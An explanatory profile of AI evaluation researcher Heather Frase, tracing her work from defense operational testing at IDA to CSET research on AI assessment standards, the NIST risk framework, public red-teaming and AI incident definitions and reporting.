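# Heather Frase: from defense test and evaluation to AI assessment

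## What did Heather Frase do before working on AI policy?

Heather Frase trained as a materials scientist and now works on how to test and evaluate AI systems. She founded and heads the company Veraitech. Before that, she was a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group.

Testing means collecting data on how a system performs, and evaluation means judging from those data whether the system is fit for its purpose. An operational test tries a system under realistic conditions with the kind of people who will use it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method for comparing AI systems. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. A failure mode is a specific way a system, or a test of it, can go wrong. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, though some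 definitions also count near misses.

Before working on AI policy, Heather Frase spent 14 years on the testing of US weapons and eight years analyzing data for government contracts. The fullest public account of this work is her biography at CSET, which is a few sentences long and contains no dates.

### Physics and materials science

Frase earned a BS in physics at Miami University in Oxford, Ohio, and a PhD in materials science at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where Brent Fultz advised the dissertation. In *Vibrational and magnetic properties of mechanically attrited Ni3Fe nanocrystals*, Frase (1998) measured atomic vibrations and magnetism in powders of a nickel-iron alloy. The smallest crystals averaged 6 nanometers across. At that size, the grain boundaries, the disordered seams where crystals meet, take up about 20% of the volume. In *Phonons in nanocrystalline Ni3Fe*,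 Frase, Fultz and Robertson (1998) scattered neutrons off the powder and found more than twice as many low-energy vibrations as in the same alloy with large crystals. The excess grew roughly in proportion to the density of grain boundaries.

The boundaries also affected magnetism. Frase, Fultz and colleagues (1999), in *A small angle neutron scattering and Mössbauer spectrometry study of magnetic structures*, reported that heating the powder to a modest 265 °C strengthened the magnetic moments of the boundary atoms while hardly changing how densely those atoms packed. Frase and co-authors (2000), in *Structural relaxation within the grain boundaries of nanocrystalline Ni3Fe*, concluded that some boundary atoms sit in energetically unfavorable positions. These atoms move to new positions even after ten days at 100 °C or a period near absolute zero. Lohaus, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in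 *Thermodynamic Stability of Ni-Fe Nanocrystals*, found that the powders' X-ray patterns were unchanged after 20 years in storage, and used the powders to measure heat capacity.

### Fourteen years at the Institute for Defense Analyses

Frase spent 14 years at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit in Alexandria, Virginia. IDA runs three federally funded research centers, which are privately managed institutes that work for government sponsors. Her work there supported the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests of major systems.

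Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to advise the defense secretary on testing, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. GAO, Congress's audit agency, counted 173 weapon programs on DOT&E's oversight list in 2025 (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). The armed services' own operational test agencies lead the tests. DOT&E oversees that work and reports on it to Congress every year.

The people who judge a weapon are supposed to be independent of the people who build it. Major General Roger Nadeau of the Army's test command testified at a February 2009 hearing that his missile defense testers sat beside the developers every day but reported through a separate chain (House Armed Services Committee, *The Future of Missile Defense Testing*, 2010).

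Frase led research teams at IDA. According to CSET, the teams developed metrics and data collection plans for operational tests of major defense systems, analyzed the test data, and wrote assessments of operational effectiveness and suitability. A system is effective if it accomplishes its mission, and suitable if people can keep it working and use it in the field. For example, an interceptor that hits its target but spends most of the year under repair is effective but unsuitable.

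The office has shrunk since then. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep staff cuts at DOT&E, and IDA's president told employees that IDA had received notice ending all its tasks for the office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*. The break seems to have been temporary. GAO found that a work stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and in June 2026 it still described an IDA center as providing analysis to DOT&E under contract. DOT&E staff told GAO that they each had more programs to cover, some in areas they did not know well, which raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls.

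### From a mission question to a judgment

INFORMS's *Heather Frase*, a speaker biography from a professional society for operations research, lists missile defense among Frase's projects. It does not name a program or test, and nothing below is a claim about Frase's own role. The 2009 hearing explains the method unusually clearly because the Missile Defense Agency, which develops the system, was then rebuilding its whole test plan.

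The mission question was whether the United States could count on the system, especially its long-range part, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, to stop a limited missile attack. That question is too big to test directly, so the first step is to break it into measurable parts. Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, who ran the agency, told the committee that its reviewers had identified 85 variables that tests must measure to validate the computer simulations of the system. They found 31 more that no simulation could represent adequately and that only flight and ground tests could measure.

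The second step was to choose test sites and scenarios that would yield data on all 116 variables. The third was to work out the resources needed, such as targets and test ranges. The order matters because a planner who starts from the available ranges and targets gets whatever data those happen to produce. O'Reilly said that planning the tests as one campaign also meant testers would not always have to repeat objectives they had already met.

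Simulation carried so much of the load because each flight test cost between $40 million and $200 million, too much to repeat. The strategy was to have the models predict the result of a test, run the test, and compare. Where the predictions hold up, analysts can lean on the model for conditions that nobody has flown. O'Reilly also listed what a tester would ideally have:

- a stable configuration of the system
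- a clearly defined threat
- settled operating doctrine
- enough resources to repeat tests under the most stressing conditions
- well-defined criteria for acceptable performance

Missile defense had none of them.

The tests also fell short on realism. Doctrine called for firing interceptors in salvos, but for the long-range system, predictions of how one intercept would affect a second interceptor flying nearby still rested largely on theory. An upgraded radar in Alaska, which the subcommittee's chair called critical for defense against an attack from Northeast Asia, had never served as the primary sensor in an intercept test. The previous attempt to fly a target past it had required Russia's cooperation, because a realistic trajectory runs close to Russian airspace.

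Evaluators then judge a system on more than how often it hits its target. In 2008 the Navy's test agency declared the ship-based Aegis system effective and suitable. The long-range system had hit its target in all three attempts with the hardware then deployed, but DOT&E still reported, for the third year running, that the system's flight testing "will not support a high level of confidence" in even its limited capabilities. Those flights had tested only the most basic version of the system, against intermediate-range targets. A December 2008 flight was supposed to test it against simple countermeasures but did not, because part of the target failed. Charles McQueary, then the director of DOT&E, credited the long-range system with only a limited capability against simple threats from North Korea.

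McQueary added that if North Korea attacked that afternoon, nobody would wait for more test data before trying to intercept. Commanders use an evaluation to judge how far to trust a system, and they may have good reason to use one they trust only a little. McQueary wanted each new block of capability to have a dedicated operational test, run from end to end against a realistic threat, with a parallel assessment of training and support. That assessment would provide most of the evidence on suitability.

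### How much testing is enough?

A perfect record of three hits in three attempts proves little. The following arithmetic, a standard illustration that does not come from Frase's work, shows why.

Suppose an evaluator wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that an interceptor works at least 95% of the time. Each trial is independent and ends in success or failure. If the true reliability were exactly 95%, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95 to the 59th power, or about 0.0485. For a less reliable interceptor, the chance would be even smaller. The evaluator can therefore make the claim after 59 successes in 59 trials, because that result would have less than a 5% chance if reliability were below 95%. With 58 straight successes, the figure is about 0.051, which is slightly too high to support the claim. If one trial fails, the evaluator needs 93 trials in total.

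By the same calculation, three successes out of three would let the evaluator claim a reliability of only about 37%. Fifty-nine flights, at the prices O'Reilly gave, would cost between $2.4 billion and $11.8 billion. Even that understates the difficulty, since real flights differ in target, geometry and hardware and so are not 59 repetitions of the same test.

Much of an operational test analyst's skill therefore goes into learning more from few trials. IDA's *Test and Evaluation* collects case studies by staff of the division that does much of its work for DOT&E. In one good example, George Khoury, Justace Clutter and Bram Lillard analyzed submarine sonar. The Navy updated its sonar software every two years and wanted to know whether each version was better than the last. It measured the median time an operator took to detect a submarine once the signal was available on the screens.

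Sea trials, in which two submarines hunt each other, had failed to show a statistically significant improvement over a decade of upgrades. No trial compared two versions side by side, and the water and the target changed from one trial to the next. IDA proposed adding laboratory tests in which Navy operators watched recordings of real encounters. Both versions of the software could process the same recording, so differences in the sea and the target would not affect the comparison.

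The design had 120 runs, 72 on the new version and 48 on the old. It varied the target's type and loudness and the sonar array, and included blank recordings to catch false alarms. The testers picked operators at random and recorded how proficient each one was. When an operator missed the submarine, the analysts kept the run and treated the length of the recording as a minimum detection time. Throwing those runs out would have made both versions look better than they were.

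The new software cut the median detection time by about 46%, regardless of the target or array. This was the first statistically significant improvement found in operational testing of the system. The laboratory test was less realistic than a sea trial because it could play only one sonar array at a time, while a real crew has to watch all of them. Operational testing often involves this trade-off between control and realism, and IDA addressed it here by using the laboratory alongside the sea trials.

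### Eight years of contract analytics

In the other long job before CSET, Frase spent eight years providing data analytics, computational modeling, machine learning and AI support on intelligence, defense and federal contracts. The INFORMS biography lists drug trafficking prevention and financial crime analysis among Frase's projects. It does not link any project to a particular job, but those two fit the contract work better than weapons testing.

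Little else about this period is on the public record. Neither biography names an employer or a client agency, or explains what the models did or how well they worked. The IDA years are only slightly better documented. Ordinary searches turn up no IDA report under Frase's name and no start or end date for either job. The dates can't be worked out from the 1998 doctorate, because neither biography states when the first job began or whether the second followed it directly.

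Secrecy probably explains part of this. For instance, DOT&E's 2008 assessment of missile defense had a classified version, and the House Armed Services Committee hearing mentioned the concerns it raised only in general terms. The unclassified background is also getting harder to find. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported the end of DOT&E's public reporting in August 2026. The watchdog group POGO now archives the office's older annual reports and oversight lists.

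## What did Frase's AI assessment work at CSET involve?

At CSET, Frase led research on how to test AI systems and decide how far to trust them. CSET is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, and CSET (2024) describes its work as nonpartisan, data-driven research on security and technology for the policy community. Frase wrote the founding research agenda alone. Most of the later work has several authors or is credited only to CSET, so it is often impossible to tell which parts were Frase's.

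### Joining CSET

Frase had probably joined CSET by July 2022. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop held that month, notes that three of its authors had changed jobs since the workshop. Frase, who was at CSET when the report came out, is not among them.

A CSET webinar page lists Frase's field as "AI Standards and Testing," while her later CSET biography lists it as "AI Assessment." The February 2023 agenda already used "AI Assessment" for the research line, so the new label probably did not mean new work.

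These documents don't include a full list of the team, but the same names recur. Mina Narayanan and Karson Elmgren wrote a report on standards with Frase, Narayanan and Christian Schoeberl worked on a guide to existing frameworks, and Mia Hoffmann and Frase wrote about elections. The current web page for the research line, CSET's *Assessment*, lists Hoffmann and Narayanan as the people involved.

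### The argument of the research agenda

Frase (2023) began *One Size Does Not Fit All* by observing that AI was becoming more capable, more widespread and easier to build. Software packages already let people with no technical training create and deploy AI without writing code. Frase thought harmful events would become likely unless standards and testing improved too.

AI systems differ in what they do and what they produce, and their makers use different tools, kinds of data and resources. Each of these features can call for its own metrics and test procedures, so assessors need a collection of methods to cover every system.

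But the number of systems was also growing quickly, so designing a new assessment for each one was impractical. Frase wanted processes that scale, which in the agenda means they are general enough to adapt to many systems but specific enough that the results help someone reduce a risk.

To show the range, Frase mentioned a system that diagnoses why a vehicle is running badly, one that screens job applicants and one that assists leaders at the highest levels of government. The agenda does not work out how their tests would differ, but one difference might be the evidence available. A mechanic can open the engine and check the diagnosis. An employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed, so an assessor has to rely on other evidence, such as whether the tool rejects similarly qualified people at different rates. The crises in which a head of government would consult an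 AI system may be so rare that there is hardly any record to test against.

The claim is hard to dispute when stated this broadly, and the agenda gives little evidence for it. It is harder to determine how much of an assessment different systems can share.

### The questions for research

The agenda had four aims:

- help develop standards, testing procedures, regulation, auditing and certification, and get people to adopt them
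- describe the range of AI products, tools and data that affect assessment
- find out what infrastructure, research or money was missing
- compare practice across sectors and countries

The basic method was a gap analysis. Researchers would work out what an assessor needs to account for, list the existing tools and guidance, and identify what was missing. Narayanan and Schoeberl's guide belongs to the second step. According to the Computing Community Consortium, it sorts about 40 frameworks by who would use them and by whether they focus on a system's components, lifecycle or characteristics.

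Frase also planned to study how other fields had adopted their standards, because an assessment process reduces risk only if people use it. The agenda warned that safe and trustworthy AI might need decades of work on standards, and that poor or unevenly adopted assessments could hold back useful AI while allowing more harm. Another line of research, on AI incidents, became a large part of Frase's later work.

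The last part of the work concerned "AI enablers," products such as low-code software that make AI easier to build. Frase wanted to know which US agencies were buying them, how much they were spending, and whether the products included a way to check the systems people built with them. None of the publications on Frase's CSET page is devoted to these products.

Frase discussed the agenda in a webinar with John Bansemer, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who directed CSET's CyberAI Project. CSET's written summary adds little to the argument, but it puts more emphasis on trust and on people's need for good evaluations to decide how much to trust a new system and how to use it.

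### The NIST framework and the profile template

The team's most practical product was a template for applying the AI Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, released the framework in January 2023 for voluntary use. As CSET explains, it groups the work into four functions:

- **Govern** means setting the policies, responsibilities and resources on which the rest depends.
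- **Map** means establishing the context in which a system could cause harm.
- **Measure** means analyzing, testing and monitoring the risks.
- **Manage** means deciding which risks matter most and dealing with them.

Each function contains categories of action, and each category contains subcategories, which describe the outcomes to aim for. The functions have no fixed order. For example, an organization might assess a system's impact, which falls under Measure, during design, training and use.

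The framework has to suit any organization, so NIST proposed "profiles," which are versions of it for particular uses. The template helps people write one. The writer first states what the profile covers and whether it describes current risks or the risk management the organization is aiming for. The writer then names everyone with a stake in the system, including people who are affected by it but never use it, and records who may sign off on a task and who may accept a risk. For each stage of the system's life, the profile lists the decisions to make, the criteria for moving on, and the staff and equipment required. The template's layout is partly based on DOT&E's guidebook for planning weapons tests.

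Finally, the author ranks the framework's subcategories for each audience. CSET's *NIST AI RMF Profile Template* includes this example for the operator of a system:

| Outcome to aim for | Stages | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations with human subjects meet the rules and represent the relevant population (Measure 2.2) | Design, evaluation | Low |
| Tests measure performance under conditions similar to real use (Measure 2.3) | Evaluation, deployment | Medium |
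| Someone monitors how the system behaves in production (Measure 2.4) | Deployment, monitoring | High |

The template includes no reasons for the ranking, but the ranking makes sense. If the system screens job applicants, the employer using it is well placed to notice when it starts rejecting nearly everyone. The developer is more likely to have recruited the human subjects for early trials, and might rank the same three outcomes in the opposite order.

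A completed profile leaves the hardest technical decisions open. Measure 2.3 calls for tests under realistic conditions, but someone still has to choose what to measure and what result is good enough. The template helps an organization assign those decisions to a named person.

### Attacks on AI systems

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on AI systems and of defenses against them. CSET and a Stanford program held the July 2022 workshop to discuss whether security teams could treat weaknesses in AI like weaknesses in ordinary software. Frase was one of the report's 17 authors but not an organizer of the workshop. Not every author endorsed every recommendation.

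Musser and colleagues described four differences:

- A weakness in AI usually comes from an interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, which makes it hard to predict before training.
- Fixing it may mean retraining the model, which can be expensive and can make the model worse at its ordinary work. Sometimes no fix is feasible.
- Weaknesses can come and go as developers update a model, so an attack or a defense that works on one version may fail on another.
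- It is often unclear what counts as an attack. Sunglasses can defeat facial recognition, but people wear them for ordinary reasons too.

This supports the agenda's central claim better than anything in the agenda itself. Even two copies of one model may need separate security tests if their owners have trained them further on different data.

Participants nevertheless saw no need for separate procedures for AI. They thought the existing ones for cataloging, scoring and disclosing software flaws were broad enough for many AI flaws, as long as people with machine learning expertise helped apply them. Different systems can therefore go through the same process even when they need different tests. The NIST framework is based on much the same idea.

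Musser and colleagues also recommended that organizations share information about attacks, and that people generally be told when a high-risk AI system is used on them. They advised against changing anti-hacking laws for now. They wanted government to go beyond writing standards by providing test beds or enabling security audits.

### Lessons from other industries' standards

Between July and October 2022, CSET and the Center for a New American Security, a defense policy think tank, ran five sessions on how other fields set standards, using banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices as case studies. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) presents six findings and 11 recommendations from these cases. Frase was the third of its four authors.

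The medical device case is the most instructive. The Food and Drug Administration can approve a device faster if it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one. A company can make a series of small changes, each harmless by itself, and end up with a device quite unlike the one regulators first examined. The report calls this "predicate creep."

Narayanan and colleagues argued that the problem would be worse for AI. Developers adjust their models all the time, and nobody can reliably predict how a change in training data or model size will affect safety. A system's behavior can also shift when its surroundings change, even if its design stays the same. They recommended that agencies decide in advance which changes require a new test.

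International regulators let the largest banks choose, within a range, how much of a certain kind of debt to hold as a buffer against failure. A speaker said that banks typically pick the more profitable end of the range despite the greater risk. Anyone who writes an AI standard with an acceptable range should expect companies to do the same.

One recommendation, close to Frase's earlier field, was that the Pentagon create separate triggers for more rigorous testing and oversight of AI. For weapon programs, those triggers depend partly on cost, with one threshold at about $3.1 billion in procurement. Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that price is a poor guide to the risk of AI, since a cheap system can still give commanders bad advice. Other recommendations included a federal office to help smaller companies comply with AI rules and a study of how to accredit the organizations that certify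 AI systems.

### Recommendations to NIST

In February 2024 CSET's assessment and cybersecurity teams answered a request from NIST for advice on carrying out President Biden's executive order on AI. Narayanan was the contact, and the document names no individual authors. Much of it restates the team's earlier publications. The main recommendations from CSET were:

- **Red-teaming:** Testers should do more than type prompts into a model. They should also attack the larger system around it, the way people interact with it and the setting in which an organization uses it.
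- **Independence:** Developers' own staff should test the most important models, outside experts should test them under the developer's direction, and an independent organization should run tests of its own.
- **Severity:** Judgments of how serious an error is should count the people exposed to it as well as how badly it hurt them. Otherwise a long-running error that does a little harm to millions would look trivial.
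- **Access to standards:** Professional bodies should help small businesses pay for standards and should protect whistleblowers.
- **Keeping standards current:** NIST should support test beds for checking whether standards work, and run an online portal where companies report technical developments that affect them.
- **International pressure:** The United States should start talks on an AI counterpart to the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries that do too little against money laundering.

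The last proposal is the boldest, since the lists would name companies as well as countries. One weakness is that the task force judges countries against agreed standards, and *Repurposing the Wheel* had described AI standards only three months earlier as still in their infancy.

Frase and Hoffmann also wrote an article on AI in election administration with Edgardo Cortés and Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. According to CSET's *Safeguards for Using Artificial Intelligence in Election Administration* (2023), the article covered the possible benefits and the risks.

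### Public testing at DEF CON

In May 2023 the Biden administration announced that leading AI companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, would open their systems to public testing that August at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. On the White House's *Background press call on new artificial intelligence announcements* (2023), an official described the testing as an independent evaluation.

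The Associated Press directly quoted only one sentence from Frase about the plan, which described the event as a chance for talented, inventive people to test the systems "in one kind of big burst." *Vice President Kamala Harris is meeting with the chiefs of Google* (O'Brien and Boak, 2023) paraphrased Frase's more critical remark, that the event could be a novel way to test risks but might not be as thorough as a prolonged audit. A later version, *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks* (O'Brien and Boak), has "not likely as thorough" instead. A CSET notice then put the earlier paraphrase in quotation marks, as if it were Frase's own wording.

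The distinction between a burst and an audit is sound. Hackers look for inputs that make a system fail, to show that failure is possible. Their success rate is a poor measure of how often the system fails in ordinary use. To estimate that, an assessor needs a sample of ordinary use.

### Advising Meta's Open Loop

Frase was also an unpaid adviser to Open Loop, a Meta project for testing AI policies and guidance with companies. According to CSET, Frase advised on how to put the NIST framework into practice. The biography describes the CSET fellowship in the past tense and the Open Loop role in the present, but it is undated, so it is unclear whether Frase still holds the role.

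### The central claim in late 2026

Outside evaluation of AI has since become a political issue. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported doubts about the field's science and independence.

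The claim that no single assessment fits all AI still holds, but the agenda described a great many separate systems. Much of the argument in 2026 is about a few general-purpose models, each used for thousands of purposes. Narayanan and colleagues had already noted that flaws in OpenAI's GPT-4 would probably pass to the shopping and chat applications built on it. One thorough assessment of such a model therefore helps with all the products built on it, but each product still needs its own tests because it adds its own data, permissions and users.

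The agenda gives less guidance on who should do the assessing. It lists auditing and certification among the available methods but does not discuss auditors' independence or the access they need, both of which are now among the main disputes. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. In November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organizations would become "embedded assessors." According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers thought the arrangement fell far short of the employee-level access the company had promised.

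More access would not settle the matter either. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure outside evaluators produce useful work. The team's 2024 advice to NIST is more helpful here than the agenda because it separates tests that a developer directs from tests that an independent organization designs and runs.

Frase's warning about slow progress looks reasonable so far. In a March 2026 presentation, three years after the agenda, NIST (2026) still listed consistent measurement of AI performance, reliability and security among its goals.

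## How has Frase contributed to the study and reporting of AI incidents?

Frase's research agenda included AI incidents, which were difficult even to count. In mid-2023, one of the two main public collections held more than 1,100 entries and the other about 550 incidents. The two projects defined harm and gathered cases differently. Frase and several co-authors worked first on the definitions and then on how to collect reports.

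### What counts as an AI harm

Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, proposed a framework for sorting these cases. It grew out of a year in which CSET staff and annotators labeled about 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of news stories and other reports about AI going wrong. Helen Toner and Zachary Arnold had worked on an earlier CSET version. Under the framework, an AI harm must have four elements:

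- an entity that experiences the harm, which can be a person, place or thing
- a harm event or a harm issue
- an AI system
- a direct link between the harm and the AI system's behavior

In a harm event, harm definitely occurred. In a harm issue, no harm occurred, but there was a reasonable probability that it could have. A near miss is a harm issue in which harm was imminent.

The direct link means the harm would not have happened if the AI had been absent or had behaved differently. The AI does not have to be the only cause or to malfunction. For example, someone who makes a pornographic deepfake of a real person is using software that works as designed.

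Hoffmann and Frase also distinguished tangible from intangible harm. An outsider can observe and verify a tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income. Nobody can directly observe an intangible harm, such as psychological distress, although its effects may be visible. Each harm is one or the other, but an incident can involve both. For example, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model and wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. The families' debts were a tangible harm, and the model's bias against people with a second nationality was an intangible one.

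Incident 4 in the database shows how the test works. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The pedestrian is the entity, and the death is a tangible harm event. The AI system is the car's model, which was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians. It therefore recognized this one late, and that delay directly links the system to the death.

Incident 31 fails the test. A driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 because staff had not set the brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the AI's behavior did not cause the crash.

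Intangible harm is harder to judge, and CSET's annotators disagreed about it more often. In one case, a Scottish soccer club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others would say it caused the fans or the referee real distress. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) cites Hoffmann and Frase on how hard it is to tell tangible impacts from intangible ones.

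The framework handles such disagreements by letting each organization write its own definitions, including that of AI, as long as it documents them. CSET's version for the database leaves out rule-based and statistical formulas, so it excludes a decades-old equation for kidney function that underestimated the risk to Black patients and probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people. This makes sense for a study of machine learning, but a health regulator would want to know about the equation. Two organizations that use the framework can still arrive at different totals, but they should be able to work out why from their documented definitions.

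### Three ways to collect incidents

In *AI Incident Collection*, Frase and Ren Bin Lee Dixon, an AI policy analyst, examined how to collect data on AI incidents. The explainer is undated but seems to come from the second half of 2023, since it describes the EU's AI Act as due to be finished at the end of that year. They described the spread of AI as a global experiment that investigators should be observing, because tests before release do not always predict how systems perform in real use. They compared three ways of collecting the data.

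Under mandatory reporting, the law requires organizations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. This produces consistent, detailed data, sometimes including the root cause. Mandatory reporting misses incidents that fall outside the legal criteria, and it is slow to start because it needs legislation or policy. If the criteria are too broad, the agency receives many reports that nobody can act on.

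Voluntary reporting is more flexible and less burdensome. But companies may keep quiet or leave out details to protect themselves, so the data can misrepresent how common a problem is.

Citizen reporting comes from journalists, academics, watchdog groups and members of the public. It is quick to set up and good at catching unexpected harms. It seldom explains why a system failed, because outsiders cannot inspect it. Reports also tend to peak when a problem is new, so a later fall may only mean that people have lost interest.

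The explainer draws an example from financial crime, a field in which Frase had worked. A 1970 US law made banks file a highly structured report on any transaction above $10,000, and criminals found ways to move money without triggering it. A later amendment added the suspicious activity report, which has room for free text and categories that the Treasury updates as new schemes appear. Banks must file one in some circumstances and may file one whenever something looks suspicious. These reports are harder to analyze than the structured ones but much better at revealing new kinds of crime. The same trade-off would apply to an AI reporting system.

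### The argument for a hybrid

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) proposed a system in which companies would have to report certain incidents and could volunteer others, while the public would have its own accessible reporting channel. Reports would go to an independent body, such as a government agency or professional association. A single authority would set minimum requirements, which other agencies and organizations would adapt. Dixon and Frase called this framework "federated", although it is more centralized than the word suggests.

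Their evidence came from health care, transportation and cybersecurity. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse medical events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. The gap may be partly due to scope, because the voluntary system was for events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm.

Similarly, the US highway safety agency investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance, and then recorded 522 in less than two years. The comparison is imperfect because it sets investigations against reports and because the number of such cars was growing. Even so, both cases suggest that a legal duty to report brings in many more reports.

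The evidence that more reports make people safer is weaker. New York used its data to write new rules in 2001 against operating on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. Such errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, but numbers this small can change that much by chance.

The argument for common standards is stronger. More than half of US states based mandatory reporting on the same list of serious medical events, but many changed the list or its definitions, which makes their data hard to combine. AI systems cross state lines and industries far more easily than hospitals do, so separate rules would probably make data on AI incidents even harder to combine.

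Dixon and Frase made three other recommendations:

- a standard classification of incidents and harms
- an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant incidents, like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot enforce them
- research into automatic recorders for AI, which might save a snapshot of a model's technical data during an incident, much as a flight recorder does for an aircraft

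They acknowledged that recorders could expose trade secrets and create security problems. They did not specify which incidents companies would have to report, and the scheme's cost and value depend heavily on that choice.

### The OECD definition and the problem of near misses

Frase is also a member of the Expert Group on AI Incidents at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, according to Frase's OECD profile. The group discussed two papers meant to give governments a common language for incidents. Frase is among the dozens of experts thanked in both papers but is not listed as an author of either.

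Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights
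- harm to property, communities or the environment

This is broader than the CSET framework, which requires a direct link. It also explicitly covers harm from development, so a company could cause an incident before releasing anything, for instance by training a model on proprietary information.

Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, adopted the OECD's definition of an AI incident but separated near misses from hazards. The OECD counts near misses as hazards, which it defines as events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident. Dixon and Frase wanted reporting to be mandatory for near misses, because they differ from incidents only in their outcome and can show what prevented the harm. They thought voluntary reporting might be more suitable for hazards.

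However, they also drew the line around near misses differently from Hoffmann and Frase. The 2023 framework discusses a self-driving car that runs a red light at an empty intersection and classes this as a harm issue but not a near miss. The 2025 report gives almost the same case, a self-driving car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other cars are present, as its example of a near miss. Applying the three sets of definitions to a car that fails to stop gives these results:

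| What happens | Hoffmann and Frase | Perset and Aranda | Dixon and Frase (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car hits a pedestrian | Harm event | Incident | Incident |
| The pedestrian jumps clear | Near miss | Hazard | Near miss |
| Nobody is there | Harm issue | Hazard | Near miss |

The last row would matter to a company with a large fleet, which under the 2025 definition might have to report every missed stop sign, even on an empty road. Dixon and Frase themselves warned that including too many kinds of events could overwhelm a reporting system.

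### What a report should contain

The main purpose of the 2025 report was to list the information that a mandatory incident report should include. Dixon and Frase compared existing AI databases and frameworks with reporting systems in other industries and arrived at nine components:

- whether harm occurred or nearly occurred
- the type of harm
- what contributed to it, with technical faults recorded separately from factors such as misuse and weak governance
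- how severe it was, including how many people it exposed, how long it lasted, whether it can be remedied and whether people could challenge or opt out of the system's output
- technical documents describing the system, the model and the training data
- the context, including the system's purpose, the sector, the dates, the location and the safeguards already in place
- who provided, operated or deployed the system and whom it affected, including whether those people were users
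- what the organization did in response
- an assessment of the ethical impact

The existing AI incident databases were weakest at recording technical detail and severity. Reporting systems in transportation and health care were also better at recording which safeguards were in place, which helps investigators see what failed.

For the type of harm, Dixon and Frase chose the OECD's seven categories over CSET's division into tangible and intangible harm. The OECD's categories are physical, environmental, economic, reputational, psychological, public interest and human rights. CSET's simpler division is more flexible, but they thought regulators needed more descriptive categories to analyze reports in bulk.

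Much of this information could come only from the company that built the system. Dixon and Frase therefore suggested a shorter form for the public, covering what happened, which system was involved and the circumstances. They expected investigators to fill in some of the missing details later. They recommended collecting the facts needed to rate an incident's severity but left the rating itself to future research.

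The OECD's second paper addressed the same problem across countries. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 criteria for reporting incidents so that governments could compare them and learn from harms elsewhere while still deciding for themselves how to respond. They wanted countries to agree on a format early because aligning separate national systems later would be costly.

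Perset and colleagues started with 88 possible criteria from four sources. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 others. One source was the AI Incident Database, including the taxonomy CSET had built for it.

Only seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI relates to the incident, who is reporting it, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country and the name of the system are optional. This keeps the form easy for the public to use, but it could make it hard to tell whether two vague reports describe the same incident.

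### The AI Incident Database

Frase also helps govern the AI Incident Database, which supplied many of these cases. The Responsible AI Collaborative, the organization behind the database, has three voting board members: Frase, Patrick Hall of George Washington University and Kristian Hammond of Northwestern University. The hybrid reporting proposal, published in March 2024, disclosed that Frase was on the board. The database credits Frase with contributing to "AI incident research and frameworks for AI incident reporting." Sean McGregor, who launched the database, is its executive director, and Daniel Atherton is its lead editor.

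The database depends on what people report publicly. When Hoffmann and Frase checked in March 2023, more than 99% of its reports were in English. They thought the database probably undercounted incidents worldwide, overrepresented newsworthy harms and missed many problems that occurred before a system's release. The reports also rarely contained much technical detail.

The database also depends on a few people. The site credits Atherton with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93. This makes trends hard to interpret. Dixon and Frase used the database's rising count in 2024 to show that incidents were increasing, and they probably were. But the count would also rise if journalists covered AI more or if editors had more time.

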